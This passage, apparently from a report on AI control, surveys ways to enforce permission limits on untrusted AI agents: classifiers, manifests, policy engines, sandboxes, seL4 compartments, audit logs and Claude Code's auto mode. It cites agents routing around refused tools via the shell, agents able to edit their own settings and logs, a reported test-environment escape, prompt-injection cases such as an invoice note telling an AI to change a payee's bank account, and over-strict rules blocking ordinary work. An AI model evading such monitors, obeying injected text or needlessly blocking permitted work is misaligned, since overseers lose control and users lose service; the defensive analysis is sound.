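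Noyan recommends thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the high, middle and low risk tiers. By the formula, these suit a company for which wrongly granting costs 4, 1.5 and 0.67 times as much as wrongly withholding. The results for RoBERTa-large show what different thresholds trade away:

| Thresholds (high / middle / low risk) | Tasks denied a needed permission | Average excess weight granted |
|---|---|---|
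| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.65 |
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.97 |

The recommended thresholds grant less excess permission than a flat threshold of 0.5 without denying more tasks. A flat threshold of 0.8 reduces the excess further but denies six more tasks in every hundred.

The formula requires an estimate of the damage and scores that are accurate as probabilities. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, sort tools into tiers by whether an action is reversible, whether outsiders can see it and whether it transfers anything of value. They put doubtful cases in the higher tier, because rating a tool too high only adds an authorisation step, while rating it too low can expose something dangerous. They concede that rating tools one at a time misses dangerous combinations, so the company should rate each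 permission by what it adds to what the agent can already do.

### Forbidden pairs

Noyan also tested three rules against dangerous pairs of permissions. One rule removes web requests from any agent that can read the database, except in the department whose work requires both. The rules had no effect when used with the classifier, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then tested them as a backstop, without the classifier and with each agent given every permission its department's ceiling allows. The rules cut the weighted ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics.

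These problems arise because the rules apply before the task starts. A department's ceiling contains both permissions of a pair even if the task won't use both, and 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would not have used both. Noyan therefore wants the system to enforce the pairs during the run, letting the agent use either permission and then refusing it the other. Muruaga's monitor works this way, though Noyan has not tested the approach. Such a rule is still a permission limit, but it protects less than withholding the credential because the agent may find a way around the monitor that enforces it.

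*AGENTCAP* (2026) instead prevents an agent from holding both permissions at the same time. That alone would not stop an agent from reading customer records, giving up database access and then sending out what it had read.

### Manifests for tools

A manifest lists everything a tool may access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) produces manifests for MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. It adapts Android's app permissions into a fixed vocabulary of capabilities, such as reading files or opening outgoing connections. A language model reads a server's code and documentation five times, each time drafting a manifest with a reason for each capability. A second model merges the drafts, and software rejects any capability outside the vocabulary. The developer then reviews the result. When the server runs, the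 user limits each capability to specific resources, such as a particular folder or web address.

The headline accuracy of 80.9% means that 17 of 21 developers accepted the manifest generated for their server. Bühler and colleagues had sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, but 74% did not respond, and four who did were still discussing theirs. The researchers' own check of 48 servers is more informative. They compared the generated manifests with ones that two of them wrote by hand, and 28 of the 48 matched exactly. In total, the generated manifests left out 23 capabilities and added six. None of the developers who replied had pointed out a missing capability, which suggests that a quick review won't find them all.

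Users will notice if a missing capability stops part of a server from working, but excess capabilities can go unnoticed for years because everything works. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find excess permissions among those that a code repository's rules request for a coding agent. The method removes one permission, reruns the task and flags the permission if the task still succeeds. The result holds only for the tasks tested.

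Even an accurate manifest is too broad for most tasks, because it has to cover everything the tool is for. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. In AgentBound, the user narrows the access by choosing folders and addresses, so a careless choice can undo the developer's careful work. A manifest also cannot prevent misuse of the access it grants. In one attack that Bühler and colleagues tried, a time-zone tool's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. Their system could not block the attack, because neither tool went beyond its manifest.

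### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write the limit as code. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a model translate 372 plain-language access rules into code for Open Policy Agent, a program that decides whether to allow a request. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the translations passed every check. Splitting each rule into its parts and testing the code raised this to 50.3%.

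Many of the mistakes made the rules too broad. For example, a rule about the nurse assigned to a patient could become a rule about all nurses. With the single prompt, 62.5% of the rules meant to forbid something were wrong. Often the code failed to allow the action instead of explicitly forbidding it, so another rule could still allow it. This code compiles without errors, so to catch the mistake, someone has to test it with requests it should refuse.

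Automatically generated limits can also be too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. One model drafts the rules, a program checks them for contradictions and rules with no effect, and other models judge whether their meaning is right. The first model redrafts the rules until they pass. When the researchers applied them to recorded runs of an agent that works with medical records, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to write anything.

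Mondl and colleagues present this as thorough coverage of a safety policy with 88 rules. But it could equally mean that the agent could hardly do its job, and they did not measure how useful it remained. The rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing. A working agent might learn to do that after one refusal, but a recording can't adapt. In field tests, the researchers found a more serious problem with narrow rules. When the rules make an agent much less useful, developers tend to switch the protection off entirely, which can leave the agent with every permission.

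*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates an agent's rules during a task, so they don't have to be right at the start. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on how the agent may use it, and any call that matches no rule fails. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model writes the first policy from the request alone, allowing only a search for Alice's email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient.

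A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and it takes effect immediately. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the policy-writing model adds a rule that permits this, the solver will classify the new rule as an expansion, and the approver will have to decide whether to approve the change. Only 6% of the updates in the researchers' tests were expansions, so a person would have few to review.

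The company also has to trust the model that writes the first policy, unless a person reviews it. In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and as the policy writer. That is reasonable under their assumption that attacks come from text the agent reads. But an untrusted model would then be setting its own limits, so the company would need a trusted model or a person to write the policy.

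### When an updated policy stops being a fixed limit

Whether Progent's policy is a permission limit depends on how the company handles expansions. If the company turns updates off, the first policy is a fixed limit for the whole run. If it denies every expansion, the policy can shrink but can't grow beyond its first version. If a person approves expansions, the first policy is a limit only until the first approval, and each approval is a live check that can be wrong. If the system approves every expansion automatically, the policy-writing model can add permissions in response to whatever the agent has just read. Shi and colleagues used this last setting in their main tests to represent a careless user. The attack success rate still fell sharply, but that protection came from the policy-writing model's judgement, not from a fixed limit.

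A limit can depend on events during the run and still be fixed. Iyer and Babu hide the tool for sending email until the system has a record that the recipient is confirmed. This works as long as only trusted software can create that record. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge the record, the protection collapsed.

Progent can also keep part of its policy fixed under every setting, through generic rules that people write by hand for all tasks. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy can never allow more than the generic rules do. Their procedure doesn't guarantee this, because a call that no generic rule mentions passes to the task's policy, which may allow it. Only an explicit prohibition is safe from later updates, so if the company never wants the maintenance agent to send customer records outside, it has to write a generic rule that forbids it.

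People who write rules may hesitate to forbid anything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds set standing rules for an agent that could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent was running. Under these rules, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

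## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The idea of a reference monitor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders off the machine, but Anderson assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user who could write and run programs. An untrusted model is in much the same position, since it already has an account, tools and a task.

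### Three demands on a reference monitor

Anderson made three demands of the monitor that checks each program's use of data, devices and other programs:

- **Every action passes through it.** If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two demands themselves.
- **No program can tamper with it.** A user who can alter the monitor can remove any limit.
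- **It is small enough to verify.** People have to be able to analyse and test it completely, or they can't know that it works in every case.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, which ran with that check switched off. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson added that a system's security is still unknown after testers fail to break in, because the result depends so much on who the testers are.

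### Why a rule in a prompt is not enough

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules written in a prompt meet none of the three demands. Suppose the maintenance agent's prompt forbids it to merge code. The merge tool still runs whenever the model calls it, so the action doesn't have to pass any check. The rule is also open to tampering, because it reaches the model as text alongside files, web pages and tool results, and the model can't reliably tell which of these has authority. Software that shortens long conversations can also drop the rule. To verify the rule, someone would have to establish how the model responds to it in every possible context.

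Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three models to require explicit approval for any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 proposed actions five times. Even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable, the five answers agreed for only 48.7% to 71.3% of actions, depending on the model. Jing also reports that the models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. This probably overstates how often they ignored the instruction, because Jing's headline figures count a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request.

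Many products still rely on plain-language rules that the agent's own model interprets. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found 14 that let users write policies. These policies are mostly files of such rules, like Claude Code's CLAUDE.md.

A monitor outside the model can do much better. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor can hold an agent to a set of rules regardless of how the model behaves. The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every effect and identifies it correctly, and whether it can do so depends on where the company puts the monitor.

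### Five places to enforce a limit

If the maintenance agent tries to post a customer record to an outside debugging service, different parts of the attempt are visible in different places.

| Place | What is visible there | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A program reads a file and opens a connection | The purpose of either, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Sandbox | Every file change and network request that crosses its boundary | What happens inside it, and the reason for a request |
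| Network gateway | The destination, and the contents if the gateway decrypts them | Anything the agent does without the network |
| Credential service | A request to use the database password | What the agent does with the record afterwards |
| Policy engine in front of the tools | The tool's name, its arguments and the user it acts for | What the tool does once it runs, and any action through another tool |

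**Operating system.** Every file, process and connection goes through the operating system, so an agent can't avoid its rules by choosing another tool. But those rules can refer only to files, processes and connections, so they can't express a limit such as "refund at most £50".

**Policy engine.** A policy engine can express that limit, but it is easier to bypass. Li and colleagues found that the file tool in Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, refused to write outside the project folder. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the command line instead, four times after the file tool had refused. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports the same problem with an engine on a separate machine. When the agent software kept its built-in tools, the model used those and never contacted the engine. The company therefore has to remove or confine every tool that duplicates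 one the engine controls.

A sandbox avoids the problem of duplicate tools. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a small virtual machine, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has written all reach the boundary as the same kinds of file and network operations. Checking adds about two milliseconds to each operation. Its confinement, which ensures that no effect leaves the sandbox unless the monitor releases it, holds even against a fully hostile agent. Its authorization, which determines what to release, is weaker, partly because it depends on where data came from, and an agent can hide that by deliberately encoding the data.

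If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent has to send its context to those servers, which also leaves a permanent opening in the boundary. Hempel and colleagues treat this connection as internal and assume the provider is not working with the attacker.

**Network gateway.** A gateway has to carry traffic from every program. Li and colleagues found that the web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but an ordinary shell command reached an internal machine without that check. Even a gateway that carries all traffic can't distinguish a library download from an upload of customer records to the same site unless it decrypts the traffic. A gateway can also have flaws of its own, and OpenAI models escaped a test environment through such a flaw in July 2026.

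**Credential service.** Kodathala's system keeps passwords and access tokens away from the agent's machine. The agent writes a placeholder, and the service inserts the real credential only after authorising the call. A tool that bypasses the service has no credential to use. The service doesn't protect against actions that need no credential, such as deleting a local file.

A company can enforce limits in more than one of these places, but it has to keep the limits consistent. Jing's policy gate allowed work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox beneath it did not. Mismatches like this blocked six of 54 ordinary tasks that the gate had approved.

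### A compartment for each agent and tool

Containers, the usual way to isolate software, put one boundary around the whole agent, so every tool inside has the same access. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) draws much finer boundaries and enforces them with seL4, a very small kernel (the core of an operating system) with about 10,000 lines of code. Machine-checked proofs show that the code meets its specification and that a program can read or change only what its capabilities allow.

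Alhindi's example is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers:

- The email agent reads suppliers' messages.
- The invoice agent checks invoices against orders and deliveries.
- The approval agent approves payments.
- The payment agent makes them.
- The coordinator divides up the work and maintains the bank's list of payees.

The team has five tools, including the bank and a ledger that records who did what.

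Each agent and each tool runs in its own protection domain, a compartment with separate memory and capabilities. By default, compartments cannot access each other. To let an agent use a tool, the designer adds a channel for each permitted function. The approval agent has a channel to the function that approves payments but not to the one that makes them, and the payment agent has the reverse. If the email agent follows instructions in an email to pay someone, the payment fails because the agent has no channel to the bank.

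Agents hand work to each other through pairs of memory regions. One agent writes tasks in the first region, the other writes replies in the second, and the kernel stops either agent if it tries to write in the other's region. Agents that don't share a pair of regions can't exchange messages directly.

The kernel also supplies the caller's identity. Each channel carries a badge, a number that the builder fixes in advance and the agent can't change. The kernel passes the badge to the tool with every call. If the payment agent claims to be the approval agent, the ledger still records the payment agent. Each agent also has its own allowance of processor time, and a tool runs on its caller's allowance, so an agent that floods the bank with requests uses up only its own time.

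Because approval and payment are separate, no single agent can both approve a false invoice and pay it. Dividing these tasks between two employees would give stronger protection, because all the agents in Alhindi's tests ran the same model, and copies of one untrusted model may well share the same faults or goals.

The proofs don't yet cover Alhindi's system, which is a test build on an emulated computer. A company would also have to trust the tools, the device drivers, the program that generates the layout, and a relay that connects the agents to their model, so much more than the kernel needs verifying. Most existing agent software can't run in these compartments, and Alhindi had to write the tools as small C programs.

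### Checking the team before it runs

In Alhindi's system, the specification lists all compartments, channels and shared memory, and the kernel enforces exactly that list. This layout can't change once the system has started. The reach calculation gives the wrong answer if the company's table omits a connection. Alhindi's system removes this weakness for connections inside it, because a channel that isn't in the specification doesn't exist. People still have to label what each tool function does, and the emulator, not the kernel, controls connections to the outside.

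Alhindi uses the specification to apply Meta's Rule of Two to the whole team. A program draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to memory or to a tool that the second reads. Let R(A) be the agents that untrusted text can reach along these arrows, and R(B) the agents that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

some agent in R(A) ∩ R(B) has property C,

meaning that it can change state or send something out.

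Each of the five agents follows the rule on its own, but the team breaks it. Text from an email can reach the coordinator through the invoice agent, and the approval and payment agents through the ledger, where the invoice agent writes notes. To test this, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account seven times. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program, containing no model, that extracts four fields from each invoice. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent.

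That repair works against hostile emails, but it isn't enough if the models themselves are untrusted. All four remaining agents can see private data and change something, so they would all still need supervision under the stricter version of the rule, which treats property A as always present. The check also requires a team fixed in advance, so it doesn't suit agents that create other agents as they work.

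### Contracts in the Linux kernel

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary Linux and adds a monitor to its kernel. Before a task starts, a model proposes a setting for each file or folder on a list, and a person makes the final choice. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access, and "no_egress" lets a program read the file but stops it from sending anything over the network afterwards. The agent's program can't start until the monitor has installed these settings and read them back.

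The no_egress restriction spreads from a marked file to any program that reads it, and from that program to any helper programs it starts and any files it writes. The maintenance agent could therefore read a customer's record to reproduce a bug, but it could not then send the record out, even through a helper. Because the mark spreads and the agent can't remove it, the restriction is hard to evade, but it also blocks harmless messages from any program that has opened a marked file.

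The restriction is hard to use with an agent whose model runs on another company's servers, because the rules require cutting the agent's connection to the model as soon as it reads a marked file. An exception for that connection would let the agent send the file's contents out in its next request. The restriction therefore suits a model that runs on the company's own machine, or work that a script can finish without the model.

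ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of its 19 security tests. It slowed file-heavy work by 12% to 13% on a virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on a faster physical machine.

ContractWarden runs on ordinary Linux and, unlike seL4's channels, tracks where data has gone. But its rules cover only files, processes and connections, so it can't separate approving a payment from making one if both are functions of the same remote bank service. It also doesn't protect files left off its list, whereas on seL4 an omission leaves the agent without access. And the company has to trust the whole Linux kernel, which is much too large to meet Anderson's third demand.

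### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

Jing separates deciding on an action from carrying it out. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person as a live check. If the person doesn't answer in time, the gate refuses the action. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor later reviews the record. The gate's permission limits are 17 fixed rules in an ordinary program, so its decision on a given action doesn't depend on which model proposed it.

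The planner can submit a structured request instead of a shell command. The request contains an operation from a fixed list and the full path of the file. The gate then doesn't have to interpret shell commands. The same command can be written in many ways, and a rule that recognises one may miss another.

An approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run. The gate computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the file, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. If the file has changed in between, the digests differ and the executor stops. Each approval also works only once. Jing added both protections after tests showed that an agent could swap the file after approval or reuse an old approval.

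Jing separates a model from a program, which is safer than Alhindi's division between two agents if the models are untrusted. But the gate only checks proposed actions and doesn't isolate the programs it approves, so it needs a sandbox beneath it. Much of the system's final reduction in successful attacks came from that sandbox. The implementation has only 1,635 lines of code, but testing still found four defects that the design review had missed. One made the gate refuse every request of certain kinds, a fault that looked like caution.

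### A permitted action can still be wrong

None of these mechanisms checks whether a permitted action is the right one. Alhindi's approval agent needs permission to approve invoices, so the kernel won't stop it from approving a false one. A formal proof doesn't change this. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy engine whose core has machine-checked proofs. The engine checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but the reviewer may have been wrong to give it.

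Rules about the details of a call can narrow the gap. Kodathala's engine can allow payments only to known payees, which would stop a payment to a stranger. In one test, this rule also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee. It would not stop payment of a false invoice from a supplier already on the list. The company could add a rule that every invoice must match an order and a delivery record, but someone may have falsified the delivery record. A person or a trusted model has to examine the facts to find that out.

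### The first permissions to withhold

Some permissions are more dangerous than their names suggest. If the maintenance agent can edit the file that contains its limits, it can give itself every other permission in P. If it can alter the log, reviewers may see only what it has left there. If it can change the monitor's code or settings, the miss rate the company measured no longer applies. A company should therefore withhold these permissions before considering any others.

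It also has to close the indirect routes to them. The maintenance agent writes code, so the company should keep the monitor's code out of the repository where the agent works.

Common products don't provide this separation by default. Li and colleagues found that, with approval prompts switched off, Claude Code, Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent) and Gemini CLI could edit their own settings files. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own session records. Codex CLI's reviewing model stored its verdict in a file the agent could write to. Li and colleagues tested only whether these files could be changed and did not try to get a harmful action past a reviewer.

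The monitor, not the agent, should write the log and store it where the agent can't reach it. Jing keeps the gate, the policy file, the log and the auditor outside the area where the agent can write. Kodathala puts the policy and the log on a separate machine, and each log entry includes a digest of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the digest in the next. Someone who controlled the whole log could still recompute every digest. To detect that, the company has to keep a copy of the latest digest elsewhere.

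Agents may need to add notes to a shared record, but they don't all need to read it. Alhindi's ledger correctly identified who wrote each entry, but it still let hostile text reach the agents that approve and make payments.

A live check also has to fail safely. Li and colleagues tested the reviewing systems in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failed reply, including an empty one and a dropped connection. Both systems blocked the action every time, though only after one to three minutes of retries.

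Logs can lose entries even if nobody tampers with them. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.66% of the entries disappeared, and with eight programs the loss was 31.32%. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses but made the delay for each entry about 4.5 times as long. Without that fix, some of the agent's actions could be missing from the log, and a company couldn't find them there even if it spent its whole audit budget checking it.

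## Deciding which actions to forbid, check or allow

The company has to sort its agent's possible actions into forbidden, checked and allowed. The reference monitor refuses forbidden actions, which fall outside the permission limit. Checked and allowed actions fall inside the limit. The monitor holds each checked action for a live check and lets it through only if it passes. Allowed actions go through without a live check.

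### A procedure for sorting

The company can sort each permission by asking four questions in order:

1. **What is the worst damage?** The company adds the permission to the agent's set, reruns the reach calculation and looks for the worst new outcome.
2. **Can anyone undo it?** A team can restore a deleted branch from a backup, but it can't recall leaked records. If the worst damage is small and reversible, the company allows the action.
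3. **How often does the task need it?** If the answer is never, forbidding the action costs nothing. If the task needs it only rarely, a person can do it instead.
4. **How well can a check judge it?** If a check can usually separate harmful uses from harmless ones, the company checks the action. Otherwise it forbids the action or narrows the permission until a check can cope.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines damage and reversibility in one scale for unneeded actions. A reversible action has a weight of 1 if it affects only the user and 3 if it affects someone else. An irreversible action has a weight of 9 if it affects only the user and 27 if it affects someone else or moves money. Reading data is in the lowest tier, which would be a mistake for the customer database, because a model that has read the data only has to send it out to leak it.

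The hard cases are actions that are both dangerous and useful. Suppose each legitimate use is worth V, each harmful use costs D, and a share q of uses is harmful. The check misses a share m of harmful uses and blocks a share f of harmless ones. Ignoring the cost of running the check, checking is better than forbidding when

(1 − q)(1 − f)V > qmD.

Suppose a legitimate use of an action is worth £50 and a leak costs £1 million. If a check misses 17% of harmful uses and blocks 0.4% of legitimate ones, checking the action is better than forbidding it only if fewer than about one use in 3,400 is harmful. Cutting the miss rate to 5% raises that threshold to about one in 1,000.

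The company doesn't know q for an untrusted model, and a model that misbehaves on purpose could wait until misbehaving would do the most harm. So the company should forbid any action whose worst result it could not accept even once, and use the calculation for the other actions.

### What a check can judge

Checks are better at recognising what an action does than at working out whether the user agreed to it. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested how well 24 models recognised what an action does, using 2,643 invented tool calls. Most were decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing text. Each rule described a property of an action, such as permanently deleting data. With one-sentence rules, the eight best models detected 85% to 90% of hazards but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions, because 23 rules applied to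 every action and any of them could raise a false alarm. Adding examples of what does and doesn't count raised detection above 98% for seven models. For one of the seven, the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Language models wrote and labelled the test cases, so real work may be harder to judge, and Beno works for a company that makes such a checker.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* tests whether the checkers built into the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code can recognize actions the user hasn't authorized. When users' requests left the scope vague, the checkers approved 67% to 92% of actions that went beyond it. When the requests stated whose files or jobs the agent could touch, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of the same actions and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers derived those statements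 from the answer key, so a user's own wording would probably help less.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of a clear scope. It did not improve results for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the checker's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. False alarms on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

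A checker also needs to see what an action affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that sees only commands can't tell whose job it is. When the scope was stated, showing the checker the results of earlier commands reduced the miss rate on such cancellations from 60% to 4%. But those results can contain hostile text, so Anthropic removes them from the input to auto mode's classifier. Trusted software could instead look up the job's owner and give the checker only that fact.

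### Sorting the maintenance agent's permissions

For ordinary bug-fixing, the company might sort the agent's permissions like this:

| Permission | Worst damage | Can anyone undo it? | How often needed | How well a check can judge it | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Little, if the agent can't send it out | Nothing to undo | Constantly | Hardly matters | Allow |
| Write to a branch | A spoiled branch, once the test server is confined | Yes | Constantly | Better at the merge, when the change is complete | Allow |
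| Merge into the main version | Flawed code reaches every customer | The code, but not data it has leaked | A few times a day | Fairly well, since a reviewer can read the whole change | Check |
| Read the customer database | Half of a leak | No | Rarely | Poorly, since the harm depends on what happens next | Forbid |
| Send data outside | A leak | No | Rarely | Poorly, since the agent can disguise the data | Forbid |
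| Change the limits, monitor or log | Everything above | Perhaps not | Never | Irrelevant | Forbid |

The company can put writing to a branch in the allowed group only after closing the routes that the reach calculation found. It has to take the database password off the test server, block the server's outside connections and require a person's approval before the release agent merges. Reviewers can examine 20 actions a day, so they can easily handle a few merges.

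Forbidding the other permissions leaves some work for people. When a bug affects one customer, an employee can give the agent a fictional record with the same fault. When the agent needs a software library, it can fetch a copy that the company keeps inside its own network.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode uses much the same groups, and Anthropic's documentation describes them in detail. Each action goes through a fixed order of steps:

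- **Rules the user has written.** Users and administrators can deny or allow actions that match a pattern, or require a prompt for them. These rules apply before the classifier, with a few exceptions.
- **Actions that need no check.** Reading files and editing files in the working directory normally go ahead, except for edits to protected files. Anthropic's reasoning is that routine coding should not wait for a classifier, and that people can review the edits later through version control.
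- **Actions for the classifier.** Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and the launch of sub-agents. By default it blocks production releases, mass deletion in cloud storage and merges that no person has approved, among many other things.

The classifier treats most of its blocking rules as soft, so a specific request from the user can override them. Asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the branch's history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. The classifier should never approve an action that breaks one of the few hard rules, whatever the user says. The built-in hard rule forbids sending code or secrets outside.

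A model decides whether an action falls under a hard rule, so even a hard rule is not a permission limit. Anthropic tells administrators to use a deny rule for anything that must never run, because software applies deny rules before an action reaches the classifier.

The defaults would not suit the maintenance agent. In March 2026, auto mode's default rules blocked direct pushes to the main branch, but the current defaults allow them in the repository where the agent is working. If customers use the code on that branch, the company needs to block direct pushes in its code-hosting service. A Claude Code rule that prompts for approval before a push is weaker, because it matches only the wording of a command.

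When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. The pause after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session lasts until the user approves an action at a prompt. In March, unattended runs ended at either threshold. Under the current design, the refused action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so the thresholds no longer limit the number of attempts in unattended runs.

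### Why auto mode sets aside broad allow rules

Many users of Claude Code had already written rules that let the agent run any shell command or Python program without a prompt. Allow rules apply before the classifier, so these rules would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass it. Auto mode therefore suspends these broad rules while it is on, but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that lets the agent run a project's tests.

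Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend can't be complete. A narrow rule can also allow a harmful option that its author didn't foresee, so there is a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier.

The built-in allowed group can cause the same problem. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 253 actions by Claude Code that changed something. The classifier did not check 36.8% of them, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for cleaning up old files was missing, agents edited the underlying records directly, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the harmful actions in those tasks. Actions with the same effect belong in the same group, whichever tool performs them.

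### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's March 2026 account gives error rates for each of the classifier's two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first flags.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 invented data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
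| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through harmful actions that the first stage caught. A company could block those actions by using the first stage alone for its most dangerous permissions, but it would then also block about one harmless action in 12.

The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, and with so few cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 were also actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

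Ji and colleagues got a much worse result by making the requests vague. Auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions overall. Among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. *Explicit Authorization Scope* ran the same 128 tasks on a newer version later in the year, and that version missed 13 of 24. The tasks were harder by design, so these results are consistent with Anthropic's. But a company can't assume its own agent will have the same 17% miss rate unless its users' requests are about as clear as those of Anthropic's employees.

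### Human review and automated review

A miss rate of 17% is less alarming when compared with the alternative of having people review permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

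The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic makes the product and ran the comparison. The design also favoured the classifier in some ways. The testers had no code or customers to lose, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so they did little to test the classifier's known weakness, which is judging consent. The published results don't include false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

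In these results, a tired reviewer also added little to the classifier. People refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both the reviewer and the classifier would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Outside evidence suggests that reviewers become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared people's earlier and later reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the rise wasn't due to reviewers becoming more lenient overall. The agents' code might have improved, but growing workload and habit fit the other changes better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces part of the problem to the approval prompts. User review played a part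 in 105 of 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

People object more often to whole plans than to single actions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. The maintenance agent's reviewers should therefore see each complete change before it is merged, never a stream of single commands.

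*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes customers who already divide the work this way. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid recursive deletion and leave most other decisions to the classifier. One of them personally checks any code review that Claude writes for a colleague. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call when working on production systems. Anthropic sells the product and chose these success stories, so they illustrate the practice but don't show how well it works.

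### The dispute over fixed rules and live judgement

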